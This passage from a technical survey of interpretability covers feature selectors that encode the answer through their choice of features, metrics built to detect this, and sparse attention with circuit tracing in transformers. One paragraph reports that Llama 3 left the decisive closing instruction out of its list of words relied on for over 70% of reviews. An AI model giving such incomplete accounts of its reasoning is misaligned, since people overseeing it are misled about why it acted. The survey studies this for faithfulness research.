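The definition of sufficiency greatly affects the explanation's size. For the same digits, the subset was 36 times as large when the other pixels were set to zero as when they were set to random values. The robust definition allows each of the other pixels to change by at most 0.12. If a network's prediction stayed the same under all such changes to the whole image, even an empty subset would count as sufficient. A tiny subset may therefore mean that the network is insensitive to small changes, not that its prediction depends on only a few pixels.

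Another reason for caution about the results for random words is that it's unclear how much the network had learned about which words to keep. Its subsets of 49.70% and 53.69% are close to the 50% that Bassan and colleagues found in a test on digits when they made the penalty on size very weak. They attribute that figure to an arbitrary selection left over from the network's random starting values. The paper doesn't compare the subsets of words with random halves of the same texts.

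Sufficient subset training took about a thousandth of a second per IMDb review, while SIS, which searches for a sufficient subset after training, took 14.9 seconds. SIS's subsets were smaller, at 22.57% of the text, and were sufficient almost as often, at 97.89%. But SIS explained an ordinary network, while sufficient subset training explained one trained on masked inputs. The comparison can help someone choose a system to deploy, but it doesn't show which method explains a given network better.

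Training on masked inputs addresses a common objection to deletion tests, which is that the network is unfamiliar with such inputs. It also lets the two outputs adapt to each other. A 0.65% subset is about five of a digit's 784 pixels. So few pixels could hardly distinguish ten digits by their appearance, so the network may have learned to pick different pixels for different digits.

Brinner and Zarrieß made the opposite choice. Their model also classifies the full text, and it produces a separate mask for each class. Training rewards a mask if the model recognises the class from the kept text but not from the remainder. The classifier is not trained to do better on these masked texts, so it is less able to adapt to the masks. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that the rationales therefore explain the classification instead of determining it. However, the masked texts remain unlike those the classifier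 learned from, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it used the same words in the full text. Because the prediction comes from the full text, the model also lacks FRESH's guarantee that the predictor received nothing outside the rationale.

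## How the choice of features can carry the answer

A selector that reads the whole input can compute the answer and pass it on through its choice of features, which researchers call encoding. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained L2X, a selector and predictor from 2018, to choose one of the 784 pixels in each image and name the digit from that pixel alone. L2X named the correct digit 96.0% of the time.

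The predictor must be getting information from the pixel's position as well as its brightness. A pixel that is either light or dark supports only two different guesses, so with ten about equally common digits, no fixed pixel could give an accuracy much above 20%. But if the selector picks one spot for every 3 and another for every 8, the predictor only has to learn which spot goes with which digit. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to an evaluator that had been trained on random subsets of pixels, and so had never learned which spots L2X picks for which digits. Its accuracy was 11.4%, little better than guessing.

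The selected pixel doesn't explain how L2X recognised the digit, because the selector had already recognised it before the predictor received the pixel. People call such models faithful by construction because the predictor receives only the selected features, and L2X's predictor did receive only that pixel.

### Training the selector and predictor together

L2X works as follows:

1. The selector computes a score for every feature.
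2. It makes $k$ random choices of one feature each, favouring high scores. A smooth approximation puts nearly all of each choice's weight on one feature, so that gradients can pass through.
3. Each feature's mask entry is its largest weight in any of the $k$ choices.
4. The predictor receives the features multiplied by the mask, and training adjusts both networks to make the correct label more probable.

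The user sets $k$, which limits every example to the same number of features, but INVASE lets the number vary between examples. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being selected and samples each one independently, much like the sampled word gates in the previous section. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes INVASE as three models: the selector, the predictor, and a baseline that receives all the features. The selector's training signal compares the predictor's performance with the baseline's and subtracts a penalty for each selected feature. The baseline makes the gradient estimates less noisy but doesn't change which selector is best.

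Jethani and colleagues write the common objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the masked input, $q$ is the predictor's probability for the correct label $y$, and $R$ grows with the number of selected features. In L2X, the limit $k$ takes the place of the penalty. Nothing in this objective requires the selected values to be informative. It rewards good predictions from few features, however the information reaches the predictor.

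### Why the best selector can be a code

Jethani and colleagues' first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the predictor can identify which features the mask removed. Under these assumptions, an optimal selector picks at most one feature for each input. With $D$ features, there are $D$ ways to select exactly one and one way to select none. The selector can therefore determine the class from the input and encode it as a selection unique to that class, which the predictor can decode. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the predictions. MNIST has ten classes, so this encoding needs only ten of the 785 available selections.

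If the label is partly random, the selector has to pass on a probability instead of a class. Another lemma covers this case with the same counting argument. Eleven features allow 12 selections of at most one feature and 67 of at most two, so a selector could round the probability to one of 12 levels and encode it by choosing one feature or none.

Another lemma concerns control-flow features. In the synthetic dataset Syn4, the label depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ if $X_{11}$ is negative, and on $X_3$ to $X_6$ otherwise. One selector could pick $X_{11}$ and the relevant group of features, and another could pick only the group. With the second selector, the predictor can still infer the sign of $X_{11}$ from which group it receives. Both allow equally good predictions, but the second uses one feature fewer, so it scores better on the objective. The same argument applies whenever each branch uses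 a different set of features.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A jointly trained model's explanation could include the heart scan but omit the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

Ellinson and colleagues prove a related result for any feature that matters only through the range it falls in, and this result doesn't require each branch to use a different set of features. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks above and below 20°C. The selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. A selector can therefore omit such a feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, with no loss of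 accuracy. $X_{11}$ is negative half the time, so a selector can omit it at least 50% of the time.

These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Jethani and colleagues measured how often trained models selected $X_{11}$, in percent:

| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100 |
| Syn5 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100 |
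| Syn6 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100 |

REAL-X, their own method, trains the predictor separately. BASE-X uses the same optimisation technique and penalty but trains the two parts together, so the difference between the methods comes from joint training.

By the lemma, the first three methods should never select $X_{11}$. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimisation, and L2X's to a $k$ large enough to allow an extra feature. L2X's highest rate was on Syn6, where it could choose five features and each branch needs only four. Ellinson and colleagues' result suggests another possible explanation for INVASE. Their own runs gave a rate of about 51%, almost exactly what a model would reach by using a missing $X_{11}$ to indicate one sign. But when they gave the features a correlation of 0.1, the rate averaged only 6% over a single run on each of the three datasets,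 so it evidently depends on which code the training happens to find.

In Ellinson and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of INVASE's misses came from omitting $X_{11}$. INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. Adding $X_{11}$ to every selection would have raised all three figures to at least 99.8%.

### Keeping the predictor from learning the code

Jethani and colleagues train their evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict the label from a random subset of each example's features. They keep each feature with probability one half, regardless of the example's features and label. Because this random choice carries no information about the label, EVAL-X can only learn from the values of the features that remain. The tester then gives EVAL-X the features that a selection method chose and measures how accurately it predicts the label.

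REAL-X trains its predictor this way, then trains the selector to find a small set of features from which that predictor is accurate. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn an arbitrary code in which the choice of features signals the answer.

On MNIST, Jethani and colleagues chose settings that selected as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model that used the whole image:

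| Method | Own predictor's accuracy (%) | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8 | – |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The gap between the columns suggests how much of a method's accuracy comes from encoding the answer in its choice of pixels. BASE-X, for example, marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none. The evaluator's figures are approximate, though. Random selection keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator almost certainly never trained on an image with a single pixel, and some of its errors could come from unfamiliar inputs. INVASE's 50.3% might therefore be too low. L2X's result doesn't depend on the evaluator, because one pixel's brightness could never support 96% accuracy.

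Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the synthetic data, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but ranked the methods similarly. On Syn4, for example, INVASE's selections had an AUC of 0.740 with EVAL-X and 0.767 with the separate models. Random subsets of eleven features include many small ones, so this check doesn't settle what happens with 784 pixels.

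The comparison also favours REAL-X because its selector was trained against a predictor with the same objective as the evaluator. REAL-X had better coverage on the synthetic data, but on Syn4, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

A test on chest X-rays gave similar results. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half the patients had. L2X's own predictor was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% with the same selections. EVAL-X reached 52.3% with INVASE's selections and 51.7% with BASE-X's. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The rankings are evidence of plausibility, because radiologists can judge whether a selected area would be enough for them to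 make a diagnosis, but not whether the network used it.

Senetaire and colleagues designed a test that reveals encoding without a separate evaluator. They placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and used only the digit as the label. A model that selects pixels from the clothing must be getting information from the selection itself. Models selected fewer clothing pixels when unselected pixels were replaced with plausible random values than when they were replaced with zeros, even if the zeros were used as in REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues had recommended marking removed features with a value that real data never takes, but Senetaire and colleagues point out that the REAL-X experiments used zero, which is within the data's range. On Syn6, values far outside the range made the selections much worse.

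### Defining encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding without referring to how a model was trained. In their introductory example, an explanation selects a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. The choice of feature reveals the diagnosis, even though neither the height nor the hair colour itself helps predict it.

An explanation therefore contains two kinds of information: the values of the selected features, and the fact that the selector chose those features. Let $E_v$ be 1 if it chose the set $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the label still depends on $E_v$ once the values $x_v$ are known:

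$$P(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \ne P(y \mid x_v)$$

In an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the value of $c$ determines whether the label probably equals $a$ or $b$, and the selector chooses whichever of the two matters. Knowing only that $a$ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when $a$ matters and 0.5 when it doesn't. If we also know that the selector chose $a$, the probability rises to 0.9, because the choice reveals the value of $c$.

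Puli and colleagues' definition allows a selection to depend on an unselected feature that is unrelated to the label. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* sets a stricter condition, which rules out any dependence on unselected values. That condition suits the loan applicant better if she wants to know what influenced the mask. Puli and colleagues' definition is about whether the selected values account for the explanation's predictive power.

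They also describe a kind of encoding that separate training cannot prevent. A reviewer might complain of a terrible day and then call the film "not great". A selector can use the second phrase to classify the review as negative, but select "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. Any ordinary predictor that receives "terrible" will predict a negative review, so the selector needs no private code to pass on its answer.

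### Scores that reward encoding

ROAR gives the encoding explanation in the coin-flip example its best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove the same for a score they call FRESH, which also tests the unselected features but removes the selected ones without leaving a gap. In the different FRESH described in the previous section, the predictor receives the selected text. That version would not detect the problem either, because the selected flip equals the label 90% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach in this example.

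EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach its best possible score. To reach that score, the selected values alone must predict the label as well as the whole input does, which leaves nothing for the choice of features to add. But people usually want short explanations, and a short explanation may be unable to reach the maximum. Suppose the limit is one flip. An explanation that always selects $c$ doesn't encode, but $c$ alone says nothing about the label, so its average log-probability is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The encoding explanation gets

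$$0.9 \log 0.7 + 0.1 \log 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

which is better. EVAL-X therefore ranks an encoding explanation above one that doesn't encode.

STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\bigr]$$

The second term is the mutual information between the choice of features and the label once the selected values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to predict, from the selected values with and without the label, whether the selector would choose that set. If adding the label changes the classifier's prediction, the choice and the label share information that the values don't contain.

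For the coin flips, the mutual information is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value Puli and colleagues used throughout, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.48. The explanation that always selects $c$ stays at −0.69, which is also the score for predicting from the overall frequency of the labels. No explanation free of encoding can score lower than that.

The proof shows that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough $\alpha$ gives the non-encoding one the higher score. $\alpha$ must be larger when the encoding is weaker. At $\alpha = 20$, an explanation with a mutual information of 0.001 would lose only 0.02 points, so weak encoding could still go unnoticed. A larger $\alpha$ would catch more of it but would also magnify errors in the mutual information estimate.

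Puli and colleagues compared the scores on images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determines which of two animal photographs sets the label, "dog" or "cat". Higher is better in every column:

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
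| The animal that matters, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position gives the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. When the researchers limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal but not the colour for every image in the dataset. In the earlier experiments, where it could select as many features as it needed, REAL-X had always selected the control-flow feature. A strict limit on selection can therefore bring back the omission that REAL-X was meant to prevent.

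Encoding also occurs in explanations written by language models. In 2024, Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to classify short reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives describing the day and the film. For over 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

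### Which assumptions hold for sparsemax masks

Neither Jethani and colleagues nor Puli and colleagues tested sparsemax models, and the lemmas cover binary masks, so extending them to TabNet is an inference. Several of their assumptions hold for TabNet. Its selector and predictor train together, and the selector takes every feature as input before it computes the first mask. The predictor can also usually detect which features have zero weight. Ellinson and colleagues note that any fixed value can mark a removed continuous feature, because the real feature almost never takes exactly that value. TabNet's zeros are fixed values of this kind.

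The lemmas require a penalty that always grows with the number of selected features, but TabNet penalises the entropy of each mask, which can be lower when more features are selected. For example, the mask (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) selects three features and has an entropy of 0.11, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) selects two and has an entropy of 0.69. The proofs therefore don't apply to TabNet without changes.

The first lemma's conclusion holds only in part for TabNet. If single-feature masks can encode every class, TabNet can predict perfectly with zero entropy, which is the best possible value for both parts of its objective. But encoding is no longer the only kind of optimum, because a TabNet with three steps could also have zero entropy by selecting three informative features, one per step.

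For control-flow features, the change may even help. Putting all the weight on $X_{11}$ in the first step adds nothing to TabNet's penalty, whereas INVASE's penalty increases every time it selects $X_{11}$. TabNet could then use the later steps for the features in the chosen branch. Splitting that branch's weight over several features in one step would add to the penalty, but leaving out $X_{11}$ wouldn't reduce it.

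Sparsemax can also leak information even when no selector has learned a code. Suppose each feature's score depended only on its own value, and the debt score rose with the amount of debt. For the loan applicant with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, the threshold was 0.55. Debt is missing from her mask, so its score was at most 0.55, and the predictor could infer that her debt is low. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* makes a related point about selectors that normalise over all possible selections, because the normalising term depends on features that the final selection leaves out.

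### What continuous weights add

A binary mask can distinguish only as many cases as there are possible selections of features. Arık and Pfister describe TabNet's selection as soft, and the size of a soft weight can also carry information. Suppose applicants split evenly on each of two yes-or-no features, so that normalisation turns the answers into −1 and 1. If the mask is (0.83, 0.17), the predictor receives numbers of size 0.83 and 0.17, whatever the applicant's answers. The selector could therefore encode an estimated default probability of 0.83 in the first weight. In principle, one weight can encode a number to any precision.

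Encoding the answer in the weights requires at least two features in the support, because a feature alone in a sparsemax mask always has a weight of 1. It is also harder with features that take many values, since the predictor receives only the product of weight and value. But a continuous code might be easier to learn than a binary one, because small changes to the weights change the prediction smoothly, so gradients can guide learning. Whether this happens in practice is an open question.

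Continuous weights also complicate the tests. EVAL-X needs a list of selected features, and Puli and colleagues' definition uses a binary selection. If either were applied to the support of a sparsemax mask (the features with nonzero weight), it would detect information carried by the choice of features but miss information carried by the sizes of their weights. STRIPE-X would need a version that conditions on the selected values and treats the whole weight vector as the selector's output.

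### A direct test of TabNet

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* tested TabNet on data with ten independent binary features grouped into five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Every method was trained on all 1,024 possible inputs. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with only two features selected.

The selected values cannot explain this. A single 0 rules out a pair, but a pair with no selected feature might still count, so at least five selected features are needed to be certain of the label. Checking features one at a time would take 7.5 on average, because half the pairs would need a second check. There are 55 ways to select one or two of ten features, which is more than enough for the choice of features to encode the label's six possible values.

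TabNet has several masks, so it matters which features count as selected. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes the final selection as the union of the features selected at each step. By that definition, the unselected features in the test had zero weight in every mask. They must therefore have had their influence by affecting the first mask, the only route open to such features in TabNet.

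This shows that a trained TabNet can encode the answer in its choice of features, but the setting made encoding unusually easy. The models trained on every possible input, so a code that worked in training couldn't fail on new data. INVASE, L2X and REAL-X also did better than the selected values alone allow, although REAL-X's separate training was supposed to prevent encoding.

The same paper's results on the synthetic datasets are more favourable to TabNet. With separate training and test sets of 10,000 examples, TabNet selected $X_{11}$ for 99.7% of Syn4 examples and 98.9% of Syn5 examples, while INVASE selected it for 56% and 40.7%. These rates are much better evidence than Arık and Pfister's heat maps, which came from models with a thousand times as much training data. They also fit the inference that TabNet's penalty puts little pressure on it to leave a control-flow feature out of its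 selection.

However, 29.5% of the features TabNet selected on Syn4 were irrelevant. Together with the share of relevant features it found, this implies that TabNet typically selected about five of the eleven features. A random choice of five would include $X_{11}$ 45% of the time, so TabNet's rate of 99.7% is far above chance. But selecting $X_{11}$ doesn't rule out encoding something else in the weights.

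### Replacing features with random values

*ProtoGate* avoids a learned code by using a predictor with no trainable parameters, which classifies an example by comparing it with stored ones. Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but remove the blank that marks an unselected feature. Their method, Hide&Seek, gives the predictor

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat{x}_j$$

where $m_j$ is the mask weight and $\hat{x}_j$ is a random draw from the values that feature takes in the data. A feature with zero weight then looks like an ordinary value from another example. Hide&Seek's median rate of selecting $X_{11}$ was 100% on all three datasets, and its average rate stayed above 99.4% even when the features were strongly correlated.

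The same replacement would be possible with sparsemax, but its weights must sum to one, so a mask that keeps several features would partly replace each of them with noise. In the mask (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), 35% of the income value and 65% of the age value would be noise. Hide&Seek's weights don't have to sum to one, so it can keep several features intact.

Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible in an idealised version with binary masks and replacement values drawn to fit the selected ones. Their argument works for a selection fixed in advance, but a selector chooses features after reading their values, so its choice can still encode the label despite the random replacement. Suppose one feature is a fair coin flip that determines the label, and another is an unrelated flip. The selector keeps the unrelated flip when it happens to match the label and replaces it with a new flip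 when it doesn't. The predictor then receives a value that matches the label 75% of the time, although the original flip matched it only half the time. Training is unlikely to produce this selector, because selecting the flip that determines the label gives perfect predictions.

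## Sparse attention in transformer language models

The text classifiers in the attention studies had one layer of attention just before the output, so the attention weights at least determined which vectors the final layer received. A transformer language model has no single layer like this. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head computes its own weights for each token.

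Sparse attention might help explain such a model in two ways. It might make circuits, which are sets of components that together produce some behaviour, easier to find and to test by intervention. The attention weights might also show which input words matter, as people hoped they would in classifiers, but evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second.

### What one head contributes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a running sum. Each token has a vector, and every component adds its result to that vector. After the last layer, the vector for the final token is

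$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Bigl(\sum_h a_{\ell h} + m_\ell\Bigr)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's own embedding, $a_{\ell h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model then converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. The conversion is linear apart from a rescaling, so each term makes its own contribution to each score.

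The term $x_0$ bypasses every layer. After "Barack", for example, it can raise the score for "Obama" without any attention.

Suppose a model has to close a quotation and scores a double mark 5 points higher than a single one. The direct path contributes 0.5 of this lead, the feed-forward blocks 2, one head 1.5 and all the other heads 1. The head that contributes 1.5 has a sparsemax mask with all its weight on the opening mark. Without this head, the double mark would still lead by 3.5, so the mask is not a complete explanation of the model's choice, even though it looks like one.

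The real drop may be smaller still, because other components can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same for many individual heads in later layers, although the compensation is imperfect.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, measured this kind of redundancy in a GPT-2-sized model that uses sparsemax attention. The model had to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. A search found a circuit for this task that contained two attention heads. With both heads removed, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts. With the whole circuit removed, it chose correctly on 710, close to the 640 expected from guessing. The two heads' masks could therefore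 be perfectly clear but describe a step that the model didn't need on 98% of the prompts.

Heads also depend on each other. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that together continue a repeated sequence, such as when a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of "B" also holds the information that "A" came before it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find "B" and copies it as the prediction. The induction head's attention weights correctly identify the token it copies. But the earlier "A" determined where the head attended, and that "A" may receive no weight from the head, much as the applicant's postcode had no weight in the loan model.

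Elhage and colleagues add that gradients can also miss the earlier "A", because a softmax with nearly all its weight on one position hardly responds to small changes in the scores. Sparsemax makes this worse because its gradient is exactly zero when only one weight is non-zero.

They do say that weights are straightforward to interpret when heads act in isolation, as in a model with one layer of attention and no feed-forward blocks. In larger models, the number of possible interactions between heads grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

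### Heads that learn their own sparsity

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, were the first to use entmax attention in a transformer. Their translation models had 144 heads, and each head learned its own $\alpha$, the parameter that takes entmax from softmax at 1 to sparsemax at 2. The head stores one extra number $a$ and sets

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

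so $\alpha$ always stays between 1 and 2. To train $a$ by gradient descent, Correia and colleagues worked out how each weight changes with $\alpha$. For the loan applicant's four scores at $\alpha = 1.5$, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 moves about 0.03 of the weight away from debt, nearly all of it to income. Postcode already has no weight and stays at zero. If a shift like this lowers the loss over the training examples, training raises $\alpha$.

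Most heads became denser at first, but some reversed direction after about a thousand training steps. One head fell to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3 and ended near 2, among the sparsest in the model. In the encoder, the final $\alpha$ values formed two groups, one close to sparsemax and one between softmax and 1.5-entmax. The decoder heads formed a single group and tended to be denser. Correia and colleagues speculate that these heads have fewer words available, since they can't attend to words not yet written, and would lose too much by ignoring many of them. Many heads gave weight to every word, so learning $\alpha$ did not make all the model's attention sparse.

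Translation quality hardly changed. Across four language pairs, the sparse models scored between 0.13 BLEU points below softmax and 0.91 above it.

Correia and colleagues then assigned roles to some of the heads by looking at where their weights fell:

| Role | Measure | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | Median weight on that token (%) | 93.5 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
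| Joins the pieces of a split word | Score of the best head (%) | below 80 | 85.6 | 89.8 |
| Detects questions | Weight from a question word to the question mark (%) | 98.5 | 97.0 | 99.5 |

Sparsity made the word-joining heads easier to identify but made little difference to the other two roles, which were already clear with softmax. The question-detecting head in the adaptive model learned an $\alpha$ of 1.05, which makes its attention almost the same as softmax.

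These roles describe patterns in the weights. Correia and colleagues did not remove the heads to see how the translations changed, and they say their analysis concerns how heads behave rather than explanations for predictions. The study gives some support to the idea that sparse attention makes components easier to find, but it doesn't test whether the weights show which words led to a translation. Later work on entmax attention, such as *AdaSplash-2* and the long-text experiments of Vasylenko and colleagues, has focused on speed and accuracy on long inputs instead.

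### Penalising the number of connections

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, from December 2025, makes attention far sparser, and by a different method. It keeps softmax and adds a penalty on the number of attention edges, where an edge is a connection that lets one token receive information from another. Each possible edge gets a random binary gate $g_{ij}$, like the sampled gates that some selectors put on words:

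$$P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors whose product gives the attention score, $w_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight, and $v_j$ is the information the head takes from token $j$. If the product is 4, the gate is open 98% of the time, and if it is −6, the gate is open 0.25% of the time. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of edges, which training minimises:

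$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[\text{edges in layer } \ell] \qquad \text{with language-modelling loss} \le C$$

The constraint preserves performance because the researchers set $C$ close to the original model's loss. An automatically adjusted multiplier balances removing edges against predicting text. It falls when the loss is below $C$, so training removes more edges, and rises when the loss is above $C$, so training concentrates on prediction again. In one run, the loss suddenly jumped and training returned to prediction in this way.

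Because the gates leave the softmax calculation unchanged, the researchers could start from existing models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per sequence | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 0.4% of its edges on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and found hidden facts in long texts about as often as a dense version.

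Sparsemax could not produce attention this sparse, because its weights sum to one and every token must therefore attend to at least one position. In a 64-token text where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges. Sparsemax must keep at least 64 of them (3%), while the gated GPT-2 keeps about five edges.

The fixed total also makes attention weights harder to interpret. A head must assign its full weight even when it has no useful information to move, and in GPT-2 a large share goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In the sparse version, attention to the first token drops to about zero from the sixth layer on.

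One advantage of sparsemax, though, is that a token below its threshold has no effect on the other tokens' weights. A shut gate blocks the information a token would pass on, but the token still affects the other weights because the softmax includes its score. GPT-2 divides each product by 8 before the softmax. Suppose the products for two tokens are 8 and −8. The second gate is almost always shut, and the first token has a softmax weight of 0.88. Replacing the second token with one whose product is −4 still leaves its gate shut 98% of the time, but lowers the first token's weight to 0.82.

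### Adding two numbers

The paper's clearest example is a small four-layer model, with one head per layer, that adds two-digit numbers. The researchers trained one version normally and another with a fixed penalty on edges from the start. Both gave correct sums, but the normally trained version spread information about each digit over all the positions.

The sparse version used a method that a person can follow. To add 47 and 38, it would work roughly like this:

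1. In the first layer, the position for the last digit of the answer attends to 7 and 8, and the position for the first digit attends to 4 and 3.
2. In the second layer, the position for the first digit attends to the carry, which it needs because 7 + 8 is more than 9. When there is nothing to carry, this edge is absent.

The first-layer weights nearly show which inputs matter, because no earlier layer has mixed the digits. By the second layer, each position can contain information from several digits, so an edge there identifies a step in the calculation rather than a digit. The paper shows the patterns for a few sums. For language models, it also tests components by intervening on them.

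### Tracing which heads matter

In an ordinary language model, many heads may share one function. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this overlap as the reason earlier attempts to trace dense attention usually didn't produce simple circuits.

To find a circuit, the post-training researchers compared pairs of prompts. One prompt ends "from the year 1363 to 13", so the model should continue with a number above 63. The other uses 1301 as the first year. They replaced the activations of one head at a time with those from the second prompt and measured how much the model's preference for correct answers fell. They ranked the heads by this drop, kept the top ones, fixed the activations of the rest at zero or their average, and counted how many heads they needed to recover 90% of the preference.

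To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse one needed 9. Those 9 heads had the regular pattern of induction heads. Across the other tasks, including choosing the right name in a sentence and completing a function's documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

Circuits in the sparse GPT-2 have fewer edges partly because the whole model has about 450 times fewer, so almost any circuit in it would have fewer. The reduction in heads is better evidence because the penalty counts edges, not heads, although a head that loses all its edges also drops out. The 90% threshold can also exclude many components with small effects.

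A second analysis traced how features, patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can associate with a concept, influence each other through attention. Accounting for 90% of a connection between two features took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2. Analysing a prompt took several minutes instead of several hours, because shut edges need no calculation.

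One prompt in this analysis shows the difference between the two claims. Given "The opposite of 'large' is", the model predicts "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the connection from the features for "large" to this prediction, while the original model needs more than forty. All five take their information from the position of "large", but the vectors that attract attention to that position depend on features for both "large" and "opposite". Someone who treated these heads' attention maps as a list of important words would find "large" and miss "opposite", the word that makes "small" the right answer. The researchers found the role of "opposite" by tracing what determined the attention, which sparsity made manageable.

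These circuits explain the sparse model, which differs from the original. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The overlap in individual edges was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation. A company using such circuits to explain its decisions would have to deploy the sparse model.

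### When a circuit includes every head

Sparsemax alone doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Somani searched the sparsemax model for circuits that made the right choice on every prompt, and tested each one on prompts that the search had not used. One task was to close a square or curly bracket:

| Prompts used in the search | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 255 of 256 |
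| 768 | 512 of 512 |

The last circuit was perfect only because it included all 144 heads. For quotation marks, the final search found a circuit with 17 connections that got 511 of 512 right. Both tasks require the same method, finding the opening symbol and producing its partner, so the difference must come from how the model happened to learn them.

This doesn't contradict the post-training results. Somani required every choice to be right, while the other study accepted 90% of a preference. Somani's model also had no penalty on edges, and there was no softmax model to compare its circuits with. Training with sparsemax raised this model's loss from 3.134 to 3.197.

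Somani eventually proved that a circuit with three connections handles all 1,280 quotation prompts correctly. To do this, he replaced the learned attention in the circuit with an explicit rule about tokens and positions, then retrained only the parts that carry the rule's output. The proof applies to the rebuilt model and those prompts, and he doesn't claim that the original attention followed the rule.

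### Sparse neurons with ordinary attention

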